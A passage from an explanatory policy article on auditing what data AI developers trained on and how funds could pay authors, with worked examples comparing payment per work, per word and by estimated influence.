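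This works well against a developer who cheats throughout training, but poorly against one who cheats briefly. Suppose there are 400 intervals, and the developer used undisclosed data in four. An auditor who repeats 20 at random, or 5% of the training, has a 19% chance of picking at least one of the four. For a 95% chance, she would have to repeat more than half of the training. The roughly 250 harmful documents used in the poisoning experiments would easily fit into a single interval.

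Choi and colleagues also describe a test that needs less computation. Similar to membership inference, it has an auditor check each saved copy for traces of the batches the developer listed. The test is less useful for finding data the developer left out.

Either check requires the auditor to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the inputs. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a proof for training a neural network. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving the 450,000 pretraining steps of the largest K2-Horizon model would take almost 13 years, even if the model had only 10 million weights instead of 379 billion.

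If such proofs become practical to compute, they could address xAI's complaint that disclosure gives away trade secrets. A regulator could confirm that a model was trained on a licensed dataset without seeing the dataset, but would still not know how any document in it affected the model.

### Research on the link itself

Brando wants public investment to prioritise open-source tools for auditing training, tools that estimate how likely a document is to have influenced an output, standard ways of documenting and labelling data, and independent tests of traceability and novelty. Standards would define what counts as adequate documentation and how developers should report attribution. Brando expects developers to invest too, and compares this to the risk assessments they already carry out for personal data. The briefing does not estimate the cost of these measures.

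Independent tests may be the best value of the four proposals. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark used only invented facts and a small model to show that established methods fail when many documents contain the same information, and the same team used it to develop a fix. The test did not rely on a vendor's claims about accuracy. But a method that passes on a small model may still fail on a large one, so a public programme would also have to pay to retrain larger models.

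The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. It recommends a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA together with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The plan itself provides no money. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems safe and under control. Interpretability is one of about a dozen fields it covers.

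Interpretability research mostly studies what happens inside a trained model. It could help an auditor explain how a prompt led to an answer, as attribution graphs do for some short prompts, but it would not by itself identify the training documents responsible. Governments that want to settle authors' claims would also have to fund research on tracing outputs to training data.

Few people oppose such research, but companies could use its slow progress as a reason to put off paying authors. Brando argues that the lack of attribution tools does not justify using creative works without payment.

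### Paying authors without tracing outputs

A fund can pay authors for the use of their work as training data, whatever the model later generates. Developers contribute to the fund, for example with a share of their revenue, and a collecting society divides the money among the owners of the works. This requires developers to list their training data honestly, but it doesn't require an attribution method. Brando also suggests weighting payments by estimated influence and creating public registers where creators could opt in to compensation.

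A fund can be voluntary or come with a compulsory licence, which lets developers use any work without permission if they pay. The US has had such a licence for recording songs since 1909. In December 2025, a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed one for AI training, under which authors would have no right to refuse. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, dissented and wanted an exception for text and data mining. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office recommended that the government let voluntary licensing develop for now.

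A compulsory licence would spare developers millions of negotiations. It would also spare authors from having to prove that a company used their work, whereas a legal presumption would only make that easier to prove. But a novelist who doesn't want any company to train on her book would lose the right to refuse.

Suppose a fund has €10,000 for three contributors. A novelist has one book of 100,000 words in the dataset, a news agency has 98 articles with 98,000 words in total, and the gardener has one page of 2,000 words. Many users ask about tomatoes, so an attribution tool gives the gardener a high score. The tool's scores for the three are 2, 5 and 3, and each receives

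payment = fund × own score / sum of all scores

| | Paid per work | Paid per word | Paid by estimated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | €100 | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| News agency | €9,800 | €4,900 | €5,000 |
| Gardener | €100 | €100 | €3,000 |

Paying by inclusion is easy to check, but somebody has to choose the unit of payment. If the fund pays per work, the novelist can register her book as 100 separate chapters and raise her share from €100 to about €5,025. If it pays per word, authors have a reason to pad their texts, possibly with a chatbot.

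Payment by influence could leave the gardener with nothing, even though it looks fairer because her page is useful to many people. If 49 other websites outside the fund give the same advice, a leave-one-out tool would score her page at zero. The novelist's payment would then rise to €2,857 and the agency's to €7,143, although none of them had changed a word. A tool based on Shapley values would give a different result. Because the accuracy of attribution methods depends so much on technical choices, authors could reasonably dispute almost any result.

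Payments per word could also be tiny. If a fund of €1 billion paid equally for each of the 15 trillion tokens in the largest K2-Horizon model's pretraining data, a novel of 100,000 words would earn about €9. It would earn more if the fund paid only for works whose owners had registered. If the dataset contains synthetic text, a fund that counts only what is in the dataset would pay nothing to writers whose documents other models used to generate that text.

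A fund could combine the two methods. It would use influence to divide the money among a few large groups, such as news, fiction and reference works, and inclusion to divide it within each group. Exact Shapley values for three groups take only eight training runs, which a collecting society could afford with small models. Duplicates within a group would no longer distort its share, though the shares might differ in models as large as the ones people use.
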